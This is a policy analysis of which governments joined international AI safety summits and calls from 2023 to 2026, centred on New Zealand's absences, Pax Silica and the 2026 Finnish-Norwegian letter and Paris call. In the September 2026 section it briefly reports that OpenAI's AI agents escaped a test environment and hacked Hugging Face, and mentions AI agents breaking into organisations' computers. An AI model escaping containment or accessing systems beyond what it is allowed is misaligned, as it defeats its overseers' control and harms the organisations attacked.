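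A small group may also speak more freely. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank invited to Bletchley, judged that the relationships and trust participants built there were arguably as important as the commitments. That is plausible, but organizations tend to view events they were invited to favorably, and outsiders cannot check the claim. The testing agreement is firmer evidence. It was the summit's most specific product, and the ten governments behind it already had intelligence or security ties with one another or with the United States. Clifford thought it would "never" have been appropriate to discuss such testing with China.

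One argument for inviting many countries is legitimacy. If a handful of governments define the risks, the others have little reason to see the definition as their own. Wu argued at Bletchley that governments should "increase the representation and voice of developing countries in global AI governance", as quoted in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. China has an interest in saying this because it competes with the West for those countries' support, but British critics also had doubts about the guest list. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, reported complaints about a "narrow cast list" in the week before the summit.

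The rest of the case concerns what countries may do later. A government that has helped to write a weak text may be readier to sign a strong one, and AI companies could one day build frontier models in places that have none now. GovAI made this argument about China in particular: if a major AI power does not adopt responsible safety policies, it could endanger every other state, and export controls on chips would probably only delay that. Clifford hoped for something similar. He did not expect China to join the Western testing arrangements, but he thought that the standards on the two sides might come closer over time. So far this remains a hope. None of the summits has yet led its wider group of countries to a binding commitment on frontier AI, so the claim that early inclusion pays off later is untested here. (Political scientists have studied the same trade-off in other fields, under the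 name of club theory.)

Britain planned an inclusive first day at Bletchley and an exclusive session on the second to get the benefits of both. This worked about as well as it could in a two-day event, but most governments present had no part in the one agreement about testing models.

### Does a seat bring any influence?

After Paris and New Delhi, critics complained that attending a summit made little difference, whereas their complaint about Bletchley had been that too few people were included. Komaitis and Hickock (2025), in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, reported on a Geneva workshop that the Indian organisers had recognised as an official preliminary event, and concluded that "presence alone cannot be equated with meaningful participation". Their reasons apply to governments as much as to campaigners. A ministry without computing power, research money or technical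 staff can send a minister to a summit but has trouble judging a draft about frontier models, let alone proposing a better one. They added that health, education and agriculture ministries, whose work AI is most likely to affect, are often missing from the talks.

Most of the direct evidence concerns civil society. Hickok and colleagues found that the Paris summit's working groups had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit was restricted. In New Delhi, the Indian government set up working groups and expert groups and put civil society sessions on the main programme, but it excluded civil society on the day Narendra Modi, the prime minister, spoke to heads of state and company chiefs. Hickok and colleagues write that "the contours of inclusion weren’t negotiated; they were granted." Alanoca and Okolo relay similar complaints from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser,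 who pointed out that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The organisers had scheduled the panel where she made her criticisms for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

Hickok and her co-authors are not neutral, since they work for groups that seek a larger role for civil society and ran their own side event in New Delhi, with more than 400 participants. But the exclusion on the day of Modi's speech is a fact that both articles report. Neither article establishes how much influence the smaller governments had. Showing that would require successive drafts of the declaration and a record of who asked for each change.

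The hosts say their summits were more inclusive than earlier ones, and their critics largely agree. Komaitis and Hickock credit the Paris process with progress on inclusion. Hickok and colleagues accept that India created new opportunities for researchers and civil society from poorer countries, and that the declaration formally recognises their participation. In 2023, the British hosts faced a milder complaint from some groups, who said that the organisers had shut them out and ignored present-day harms such as bias. Mian told the MPs that the supposed split between people worried about present harms and those worried about future ones was "massively oversold", and pointed to the published guest list, which included critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The list answers the charge of exclusion better than it answers Hall and Ray's complaint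 that non-government guests learned of their places a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average.

Alanoca and Okolo want the Swiss hosts of the Geneva summit to involve civil society in designing the agenda, choose dates that work for people from different regions, and help with costs in one of the world's most expensive cities. A small foreign ministry concerned about the text would probably ask for something simpler, an early copy of the draft.

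## How much absence comes from refusal or lack of capacity?

Since 2024, China, the United States and Britain have each attended a summit without signing its text, so missing invitations don't explain every absence. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of leaders published calls on frontier AI that any government could join. These calls allow another rough check, because if missing invitations explained most absences, the countries that earlier hosts had left out would soon join.

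### Governments that attended and did not sign

China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but signed none of the texts that governments adopted there. Brookings judged China's absence by the leaders' declaration, which is a poor test of refusal because it came from a small group. The ministers' statement is a better test because India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia signed it, and they were also outside that group. Still, calling China's absence from the ministers' statement a refusal assumes that the hosts offered China the text.

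Brookings's suggestion that Beijing sees such arrangements as Western-centric is a guess, and it doesn't explain why China had accepted a declaration organised by the British government half a year before. Chinese officials may instead have disliked something specific to Seoul, such as the plan to define thresholds for severe risk. That is also a guess, but it fits China's later signing of texts in Paris and New Delhi that contained little about frontier AI.

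The American and British absences from the Paris statement of February 2025 are clearer cases of refusal, though only the British government commented on its reasons that day. According to the Czech news report *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* (Aktuálně.cz), US Vice-President J. D. Vance used his summit speech to warn against regulation that could hold back AI. He wanted rules that support the technology, rejected what he called ideological interference with free speech, and said that a new industrial revolution would not happen if governments stopped developers from taking risks. The speech is good evidence of the administration's general attitude but weaker evidence of its view of the statement, which regulated nothing.

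A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, told Pineau and colleagues that Britain would sign only initiatives "in the UK’s national interest" and would keep working with France. The government also complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance in practice and weak on national security. Those complaints apply at least as well to the New Delhi declaration, which Britain endorsed a year later. The United States also stayed out in Paris and joined in New Delhi, which could mean that Britain was following Washington or that each country decided for itself.

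(Aktuálně.cz put the number of signatory countries in Paris at 61, as CSIS had. The figure probably comes from the numbering in a longer version of the list, the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, where the states end at 58 with the Vatican. UNESCO, the UN and the European Commission follow as numbers 59 to 61.)

The United States and China also reportedly declined to join a 2026 declaration on military AI, drawn up at a meeting in Spain. The declaration covers how armed forces use AI, so even a confirmed refusal would be weak evidence of why either government stays out of agreements on frontier model safety.

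These cases are few, but they matter because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. China, the United States and Britain have all signed other summit texts, so none is among the 97 UN members missing from all five. Malaysia comes closest to a refusal within that group, because it co-chaired official side events in Paris but did not sign. For most of the other 96, there is no known case of the government seeing a text and refusing to sign it.

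### The September 2026 call

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published an open letter during the UN General Assembly in New York. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The letter, which appears in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

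- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

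The letter is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. It is still closer to the subject of the Bletchley summit than anything governments had agreed in Paris or New Delhi.

The signatories at the launch were 21 national leaders from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Ten of the countries had no seat of their own at Bletchley: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and South Africa. This is the best evidence that the short British guest list left out governments with a real interest in frontier AI, although some of them may have been less interested in 2023, before AI agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

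South Africa and Türkiye did not endorse the New Delhi declaration when 89 other countries did, but seven months later both joined a letter with much more ambitious requests. Their absence from the declaration was therefore not due to a general dislike of international statements on AI.

The United States, China, Britain and France were missing at the launch, as were Brazil, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reported that Italy and Poland were missing too. Stubb had told POLITICO that he wanted the Americans and the Chinese to join eventually. He and Støre had written the letter with reluctant governments in mind, and they did not ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development. Stubb would have liked a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left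 its form open so as not to put off governments that distrust the UN.

The letter does not explain why the United States and China are absent, as the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* observed. This is unsurprising, because a government can ignore an open letter for months without having to give a reason, whereas a delegation that doesn't sign at a summit will face questions from reporters the same afternoon.

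Nine more countries had signed by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, which did not name them. That would bring the total to 29 countries and the Commission, still without the United States and China. Britain, France and the others missing in September may be among the nine, so their absence is certain only for the day of the launch.

Stubb and Støre also hosted a virtual meeting to discuss what to do next. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, wrote on 28 October that he had joined and that the leaders had discussed practical cooperation, including reporting AI incidents. He compared this with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and wanted governments and companies to share serious failures even when nobody was harmed. Interested countries could begin with a pilot programme to work out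 how to exchange this information securely before attempting a wider framework. If the pilot goes ahead, its first members will probably decide what counts as an incident and who may read the reports, and countries that join later will have to accept those decisions.

### What an open list can show about invitations

More than 160 UN members had not joined the September letter after five weeks, although all of them were free to. This does not prove that a lack of invitations was never the real obstacle.

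That goes too far, because the letter was open to new names only once it was finished. The first signatories must have seen it before 21 September, since their names were already under it. Without a list of the governments that Stubb and Støre approached, we cannot tell whether a government absent at the launch had declined, had asked for more time, or had learned of the letter from the news. The organisers seem to have begun with countries they knew well. Six of the 20 signatories are Nordic or Baltic states, and only two are African. None is in Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. Iceland and Estonia are on the list, so a small population did not rule a country out, at least if it was a neighbour.

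Before it could sign, a government that nobody had approached also needed someone to notice the letter, decide it was worth a leader's attention and clear the wording with the relevant ministries. An invitation removes much of this work because it comes with a deadline and a contact person.

### The Paris call of November 2026

The second open text is more informative because the hosts published lists of both participants and signatories. On 9 November 2026 French president Emmanuel Macron brought together the leaders of eight countries, the US treasury secretary, the heads of seven AI companies, and researchers and campaigners. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) names the governments. There were about fifty participants, some by video, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

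The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2025 Paris summit statement. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of human control and misuse for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository and to strengthen early warning of serious incidents. Developers promised ways to shut down their models, and governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. *International security of the AI* (2026), from the Lebanese site Libnanews, noted that the communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions.

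Six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed at the launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them, and a note there from the same day describes the list as open and still being updated. The table shows this list alongside the list of participants and the September letter.

| Governments | September letter, at launch | Took part on 9 November | Paris call, at launch |
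|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes (host) | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | No | Yes | No |
| United States | No | Yes (treasury secretary) | No |
| Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and 11 others | Yes | No | No |
| China | No | No | No |

Of the nine guests, the five that had signed in September signed again, and the other four did not sign this time either. France was the only new signatory. A country's earlier position therefore predicted whether it signed better than its attendance did, though with only nine guests this could easily be chance.

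Refusal seems an unlikely explanation for the 15 countries that signed the September letter but took no part in Paris. Their leaders had asked for independent evaluation and incident reporting only seven weeks earlier, so it is hard to believe that Germany or Singapore objected to a text on the same subjects. It is more likely that the French approached them too late or not at all. Refusal or delay seems to explain the absence of invited countries, and the organisers' choices seem to explain most of the other absences.

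France shows that an absence may mean little. It did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian letter in September, but in November it led a call whose signatories cite that letter as part of the groundwork. Macron's government evidently did not object to the letter's substance. It may have wanted to lead its own initiative, though that is a guess.

Britain's conduct looks similar. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the meeting remotely, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI high on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Støre had asked in September that Britain use its G20 presidency to take up the subject. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed cooperation on evaluation but added that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Her remark could be a reservation about the text, which commits signatories to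 comply strictly with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. In Libnanews's account, neither leader gave a reason for not signing.

They may also have needed more time. The wording was not quite settled on the day. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian copy omits the word from the same sentence. Japan helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention and still took five months to sign it, so Japan's absence from a list drawn up within hours is weak evidence of refusal.

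Signing did not require attending. The signatories include all seven companies that took part and three that did not: Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia.

### Staff, money and too many meetings

Some governments may be willing to take part but lack the officials or the travel money. The most direct evidence comes from Lillian Nalwoga's analysis of African attendance at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, written for CIPESA, an African organisation that works on internet policy. She found that Mauritius and Seychelles were the only African countries to send a head of state, and that just four others (Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo) sent ministers. By her count, 11 African countries, or about one in five, endorsed the declaration. She lists several difficulties for African governments, including limited money for regular attendance at international meetings, unfinished digital policies, and poor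 coordination between ministries, companies and civil society.

Her numbers also fit other explanations. She suggests that the Indian hosts had not consulted African governments enough, or that the agenda did not match their priorities. She gives no figures for travel budgets, delegation sizes or specialist staff, which one would need to distinguish governments that could not afford to come from those that did not think the trip worthwhile. The only two African heads of state in New Delhi came from small island countries, while larger countries with much bigger foreign ministries sent a minister at most, which also weakens a simple explanation based on resources.

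Existing capacity seems to be concentrated in a few countries. Rwanda co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital. Kenya attended Bletchley, signed the September letter and has the only African institute in the international network of AI safety institutes. A government with one or two people who know the subject can achieve a lot, and those people will then receive the next invitation.

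The number of meetings makes this harder. In 2026 an official who wanted to follow international work on AI safety had to keep up with at least these:

- the New Delhi summit in February
- a G7 session with AI companies at Évian on 17 June
- the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for July
- the Finnish and Norwegian letter on 21 September
- a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September
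- the virtual follow-up meeting on incident reporting, which took place by late October
- Macron's meeting on 9 November

Most countries could not attend most of these meetings, but the texts build on one another. A large foreign ministry can give each text to a different team, while in a small ministry one person may read them all, probably along with everything else on digital policy.

Travel costs do not seem to be the main obstacle to joining the most recent texts. Governments could sign the September letter from their own offices, the follow-up meeting was online, and some participants joined the November meeting by video. Yet the September signatories came from nearly the same regions as the countries at Bletchley. If airfares had been the main obstacle, more African and Pacific governments should have signed the letter at the start.

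The New Delhi summit is stronger evidence against the idea that lack of capacity keeps countries from signing. The foreign ministries of the 26 newcomers had presumably not grown much in the year since Paris. The host and the subject had changed, and the Indian government wanted a long list of signatories. Signing a declaration takes little expertise. A shortage of specialists probably does more to limit a country's influence, because judging a draft about frontier models, proposing better wording and testing a model all take a great deal of expertise.

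The case that Pacific island states are absent for lack of capacity is almost entirely inference. They have small public services, are far from every summit so far and, apart from Fiji, are on none of the summit lists. But none of them was on the Bletchley guest list or among the first signatories of the September letter, so this record doesn't show whether Samoa or Tonga would have sent someone if asked.

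### Staying out of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing

*Missing SEA(t)*, an opinion article in the student foreign affairs publication Glimpse from the Globe, attributes Southeast Asia's absence partly to exclusion and small research budgets. Most governments in the region spend less than 1 per cent of GDP on research and development, and skilled people leave. The article also cites a different motive, non-alignment, which leads governments to hold back from summits linked to the United States or China so as not to appear to choose a side.

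The article gives no example of a government that stayed away for this reason, and it overstates the region's absence. Indonesia and the Philippines are both on the ministers' statement from Seoul, although the article says Singapore was the only Southeast Asian participant there.

Its figures on readiness for AI don't predict who signs, either. On a 2022 index, Singapore scored 84.1, Malaysia 67.4, Laos 31.7 and Cambodia 31.2. Cambodia, which scored lowest of the four, endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts, while Malaysia is on none of the five summit lists.

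Non-alignment is a plausible motive for avoiding a text that only one of the United States and China supports. China signed the Paris statement but the United States did not, so a cautious government might well have hesitated, although Cambodia and Thailand signed. Non-alignment does not explain absences from the New Delhi declaration well. The United States and China both endorsed it, so a government could join without favouring either, but Malaysia and Vietnam still did not.

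Countries could also sign the September letter without taking sides, because neither power had signed it. Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which all have close dealings with both China and Western countries, signed at the launch. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country to do so. Wong explained Singapore's signature without mentioning either rival. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he said that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, and that governments had to keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries.

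## What happened in New Zealand's case?

New Zealand has signed four of the five summit texts, including the Bletchley Declaration, which it joined a year late. It has not publicly refused any of them. It was absent from the Bletchley summit and the leaders' session in Seoul, and was not among the first signatories of either of the two calls on frontier AI published in late 2026. The government has publicly explained why it joined agreements but has said almost nothing about its absences. The fullest record of its reasoning is a ministry briefing from June 2026 about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains.

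### Bletchley, November 2023

New Zealand had not signed the Bletchley Declaration because it "wasn't represented" at the summit, according to *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), a report by the public broadcaster RNZ the morning after. This is consistent with the list of signatories, which includes every country that attended. RNZ did not report whether Britain had invited New Zealand.

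New Zealand was not represented, though it was probably invited. The British government's list of confirmed guests includes New Zealand, and a host would hardly list a government as confirmed without having invited it. But the list has at least one mistake, the omission of Chile, and neither government has published an invitation or explanation to back it up.

New Zealand may have been absent because of the timing of its election. It voted in mid-October 2023, and the three parties that went on to govern signed their coalition agreements only on 24 November, so a caretaker government was in office on both days of the summit. *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026), an explainer on the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, says that a caretaker government continues normal business but cannot take significant decisions on its own, except in an emergency.

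Sending a diplomat from the high commission in London would surely have counted as normal business, but attending Bletchley also meant agreeing to the declaration. An outgoing minister might not have wanted to add the country's name to a new international text three weeks before a successor took over. This is a guess from the dates, and neither RNZ nor the later government announcement mentions it.

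### Joining up, from Seoul to New Delhi

The new government signed the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, six months after taking office. It was not in the smaller group that adopted the leaders' declaration the day before, almost certainly because the hosts did not invite it. Attending the Bletchley summit would probably not have helped, as the hosts also left out most of the countries that had attended.

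Judith Collins, then the minister for science, innovation and technology, announced in October 2024 that New Zealand was joining the Bletchley Declaration. In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, she called the declaration an important international agreement and linked it to the Seoul statement and to a cabinet decision to follow the OECD's AI principles. She did not explain why New Zealand was joining about a year after the first countries signed.

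Collins also expected important safety standards, and pressure to meet them, to come from "the international stage". This was optimistic, since the Bletchley Declaration contains no standards. But it made sense for New Zealand, because a country without frontier AI companies has little to gain from writing its own rules for frontier models. Such a country would, however, have more reason than most to want a say in the rules written elsewhere.

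New Zealand endorsed the Paris statement in February 2025, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The United States and Britain, two of its closest security partners, did not. The decision seems to have required little of New Zealand. In *The AI guardrails schism*, Griffin (2025), a technology journalist in Wellington, compared the statement's "nebulous" language with that of the New Zealand government's own AI framework for the public sector, published two weeks earlier. Griffin thought the government was in practice doing very little either to police AI or to encourage people to use it.

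Griffin also recalled a time when New Zealand brought others together. After a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed it on Facebook, Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron led an international effort on online safety. Griffin thinks it has largely fizzled out. Still, it shows that a small government can bring others together to work on a technology problem when it has a strong reason to act and a larger partner.

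In September 2025 New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, and 18 other data protection authorities signed a statement on AI and personal data at a meeting in Seoul. The Privacy Commissioner's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025) announced this with the words "New Zealand has joined", which makes the signature easy to miscount, but a regulator signed it, not the government. The authorities agreed to work out together when developers may lawfully train AI on personal information. Webster noted that most popular AI systems are developed outside New Zealand, and Collins had much the same reason for looking abroad.

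New Zealand then endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. By that point it had joined every summit text except the one the leaders adopted in Seoul.

### What Pax Silica is

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is a group of governments that want secure supplies of what AI depends on, including critical minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The US State Department launched it in December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. Other counts differ by a few, depending on the date and on how they treat the EU and Taiwan. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes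 reducing dependence on China as one of the group's purposes.

A second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, has more signatories than the declaration. Thirty-five countries had signed it by the end of the group's Washington summit in June 2026. They support rules that promote growth and investment, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and will look for ways to export their AI technology together. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, as saying that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction".

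Pax Silica is therefore not an AI safety agreement, and a country outside it has not missed out on any commitment about frontier risks. How much else it has missed is unclear. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, of the think tank ORF America, lists the usual criticisms: the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out obvious partners such as Canada and Mexico. He nonetheless thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind. The few tangible results he found after the June summit included a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up the shipping of AI goods through Panama.

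### The invitation of June 2026

On 16 June, nine days before the summit, the State Department sent an informal invitation to New Zealand's embassy in Washington. Officials from the foreign and business ministries wrote their advice on 23 June, in MFAT's *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026). They addressed it to Winston Peters, the foreign minister, and Penny Simmonds, the minister for science, innovation and technology, and asked for a decision by the following day.

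New Zealand could attend only as an "Observer Nation", represented by its ambassador and other embassy staff. The State Department had not invited it to join Pax Silica itself. Bahrain, Chile, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Jordan, Kuwait, Portugal and Vietnam had also been invited to observe.

Every observer also had to endorse the AI Opportunity statement to attend in Washington. At the AI summits, a government could attend and then decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. New Zealand also had little prospect of changing the wording. The opening paragraphs of the draft attached to the briefing differ by only one comma from those in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later published.

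Officials recommended that ministers accept. They judged the statement broadly consistent with New Zealand policy and thought that attending would give a clearer view of where the group was heading and might lead to an invitation to join.

The officials' most revealing argument was that diplomats could use the summit to talk informally with US officials and companies about getting access to frontier AI, including early access to new models. They wrote that New Zealand was likely to rely on American AI models because American technology was already central to the whole economy, and that Washington had recently begun to limit access to some models, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

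In the same month, the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to cut off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, The National reported. A New Zealand company that depended on either model would have lost it because of a decision its own government had no part in. That concern helps explain why officials wanted a conversation in Washington, though nothing in the released text suggests that the Americans had offered New Zealand special access in return for its endorsement.

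Officials were worried mainly about staff time. The ministry could pay for attending one meeting out of its existing budget. Any further commitment "would need strategic consideration" and would probably mean taking people off other work, because Pax Silica was one of many technology groups that the United States had recently proposed. This is better evidence on capacity than exists for most small states.

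They also warned that New Zealanders disagreed about AI, and mentioned the treatment of indigenous knowledge and cultural intellectual property, the demand for infrastructure and critical minerals, and the loss of jobs.

The released text does not mention China, but this proves little because the ministry withheld several passages, some on grounds that cover international relations. On 25 June, the day the summit opened, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told a business audience in Auckland that closer trade ties with China were more important than ever, according to the Asia Media Centre's *PM talks up AI and China ties at China Biz Summit* (2026). He complained at the same event that some New Zealand companies were too slow to take up AI. A government that wanted both closer trade with China and faster AI adoption would have had reason to hesitate before endorsing a statement under an initiative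 directed partly against dependence on China. It is not known whether Peters or Simmonds hesitated for this reason.

The released briefing does not record what the ministers decided, as the spaces for their answers are blank. Neither Jewish Insider's nor The National's account of the summit mentions New Zealand, but neither names all the countries that signed the AI Opportunity statement. The State Department published the full list, as reported in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and that list would show whether New Zealand signed. Until someone checks it, we can say only that officials advised New Zealand to attend and endorse.

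Observer status did not have to last long. The briefing listed Chile and Costa Rica as observers on 23 June, and two days later Helberg announced that both would sign the Pax Silica declaration that week. New Zealand was still not a member by November.

### Missing again in late 2026

New Zealand was not among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian letter of 21 September 2026. The letter was still open for signing the next day, when CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported that Australia's Anthony Albanese and Canada's Mark Carney had signed. New Zealand could be one of the nine later signatories that The Independent Singapore did not name.

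Luxon has reportedly said that he prefers to work on AI with "like-minded friends". It is hard to believe that this is why New Zealand didn't sign the September letter, because Australia, Canada and Singapore, which are among its most like-minded friends, had all signed within a day. The preference would explain more if Luxon was waiting for the United States and the United Kingdom, neither of which had signed.

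The government's dislike of new regulation is a more plausible explanation. The letter calls for mandatory testing, whereas the statement officials had recommended in June promotes a "pro-growth regulatory environment". But Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all belonged to Pax Silica and still signed the September letter. It is also quite possible that Finland and Norway never approached New Zealand, or that the government, seven weeks from an election, gave the letter low priority.

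New Zealand was also absent from Macron's meeting on 9 November and from the Paris call that came out of it, probably because Macron brought together only a few governments and New Zealand had held its general election two days earlier.

New Zealand also reportedly sent no observer to the 2026 meeting in Spain on military AI. If so, this may be the only recorded case in which it chose to stay away, but a choice about military AI would reveal little about the government's attitude to agreements on frontier models.

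The table sets out the likeliest kind of absence in each case.

| Agreement or meeting | New Zealand's position | Likeliest kind of absence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Not represented | Invited, but nobody came | Moderate: it is on the British guest list, but there is no published invitation |
| Bletchley Declaration, until October 2024 | Joined late | Had not joined yet | Strong |
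| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | Signed only the ministers' statement | Not invited to the leaders' session | Moderate |
| Pax Silica declaration, 2026 | Offered a place as an observer at the June summit | Not invited to join | Strong as of June: officials said so |
| Military AI meeting, 2026 | Reportedly sent no observer | Stayed away by choice | Weak |
| Finnish and Norwegian letter, September 2026 | Not among the first signatories | Not approached, or had not joined yet | Weak |
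| Paris call, November 2026 | Did not take part and was not on the first list | Not invited | Moderate |

None of the rows shows a clear refusal. New Zealand may have refused in the September case, but confirming that would require a statement from the government or from the Finnish and Norwegian organisers.

### A light touch at home

The government's domestic policy encourages AI and leaves the rules mostly as they are. Its national strategy, published in July 2025, urges small and medium-sized businesses to use AI and seeks foreign investment, but contains no new regulations. In the June briefing, MFAT called this a "non-regulatory approach" that relies on existing law. The international projects highlighted in MBIE's *International collaboration and investment*, the business ministry's page on that part of the strategy, are also practical. They include a $12 million research programme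 with Singapore on AI and healthy ageing, and New Zealand's turn to chair a meeting of the Digital Nations, a network of digitally advanced countries, in 2027.

New Zealand hopes to earn money from AI mainly through data centres. It has a cool climate and room to build more renewable power. Invest NZ, the agency that seeks foreign capital, has been recruiting local energy and construction companies and arranging visits with firms such as Nvidia and Microsoft, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* (2026). The government also hopes to use AI in its own offices. When the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced plans to cut another 8,700 public service jobs, she expected AI to make up for some of the lost staff.

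This policy did not stop New Zealand from signing the summit texts. It joined the Bletchley Declaration nine months before it published a strategy without regulations. The strategy did not breach the declaration, which leaves each country to decide what action is appropriate. The Trump administration and the New Zealand government both favoured light regulation, but only New Zealand signed the Paris summit text.

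Critics think New Zealand's light-touch approach to AI regulation will eventually do harm. Andrew Lensen, who lectures on AI at Victoria University of Wellington, told The Spinoff that the country "continues to fall behind on regulation". He said this could damage its reputation, because its trading partners all have some form of AI regulation and a country without any looks out of touch. He suggests copying much of what Australia or the EU has done, which would also make compliance easier for technology companies. New Zealand could then add rules for its own needs, such as data sovereignty and the government's obligations under Te Tiriti, the founding treaty between the Crown and Māori.

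Lensen's claim about reputation is less convincing than the argument for copying. He offered no case of a country losing trade or influence because it lacked AI rules, and in the same summer the United States was collecting signatures for lighter ones. Griffin had suggested in 2025 that a permissive country might attract AI companies and researchers. But a small country gains little by designing rules from scratch, rather than copying them, when its companies use the same products as Australia's.

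Lensen also wants an office of AI in the centre of government, like the one Albanese announced in July 2026, and calls it an "easy win". Gehan Gunasekara, who specialises in privacy law at the University of Auckland, agrees. He cited the office of the privacy commissioner as a precedent, which New Zealand created in 1991, two years before its privacy law came into force. An office of AI could also help the government deal with foreign invitations, though neither of them proposed it for that purpose. Two ministries prepared the Pax Silica briefing, and within a day they wanted a decision from two ministers and copies sent to the prime minister and seven other ministerial portfolios.

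Gillespie made a separate complaint in *Prioritise the greatest risks* (September 2026) that New Zealand needed a stronger strategy on global AI risk.

The opposition parties concentrated on data centres, which currently need the same permissions as any other building. The Greens proposed a one-year moratorium on new consents for them, which co-leader Chlöe Swarbrick called breathing room to write better rules. Labour wanted operators to underwrite new renewable electricity so that households would not pay for the extra demand. Industry leaders replied that newer cooling systems use much less water and that long contracts with data centres help to finance wind and solar farms. However, no specific regulation requires developers to use these cooling systems or protect the domestic grid, so both depend on the developers' goodwill.

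By early August, only the Greens had published any AI policy for the election, and The Spinoff described no party proposals about summits or treaties. New Zealand's absences seem to have caused its government little political trouble at home, and ministers usually don't explain an absence unless they are under pressure to.

### After the election of November 2026

The election of 7 November left no leader in a position to sign many agreements. The final count, published on 27 November, gave Luxon's National Party and its partners, ACT and New Zealand First, 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. The Associated Press' *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election* (2026) reports that the Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, acknowledged he could not form a government either. The deadlock makes the Greens' moratorium and Labour's electricity rule unlikely to become law soon. Luxon needs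 the support of Opportunity, a centrist party that won seven seats and is new to parliament.

Until the parties agree, Luxon's ministers are a caretaker government, as their predecessors were during the Bletchley summit. Adding New Zealand's name to the September letter or the Paris call would create no legal duty, so they could perhaps treat it as normal business. They could also consult the other parties first. But there was no sign by 27 November that they had done either, and the post of foreign minister may itself have been part of the coalition talks.

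Coalition talks after the 2023 election took 40 days and involved three parties, and this time four have to agree. Parliament must meet by 14 January 2027, even if no new government has formed, and the Geneva summit follows in June.

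## What does a small state lose by being absent?

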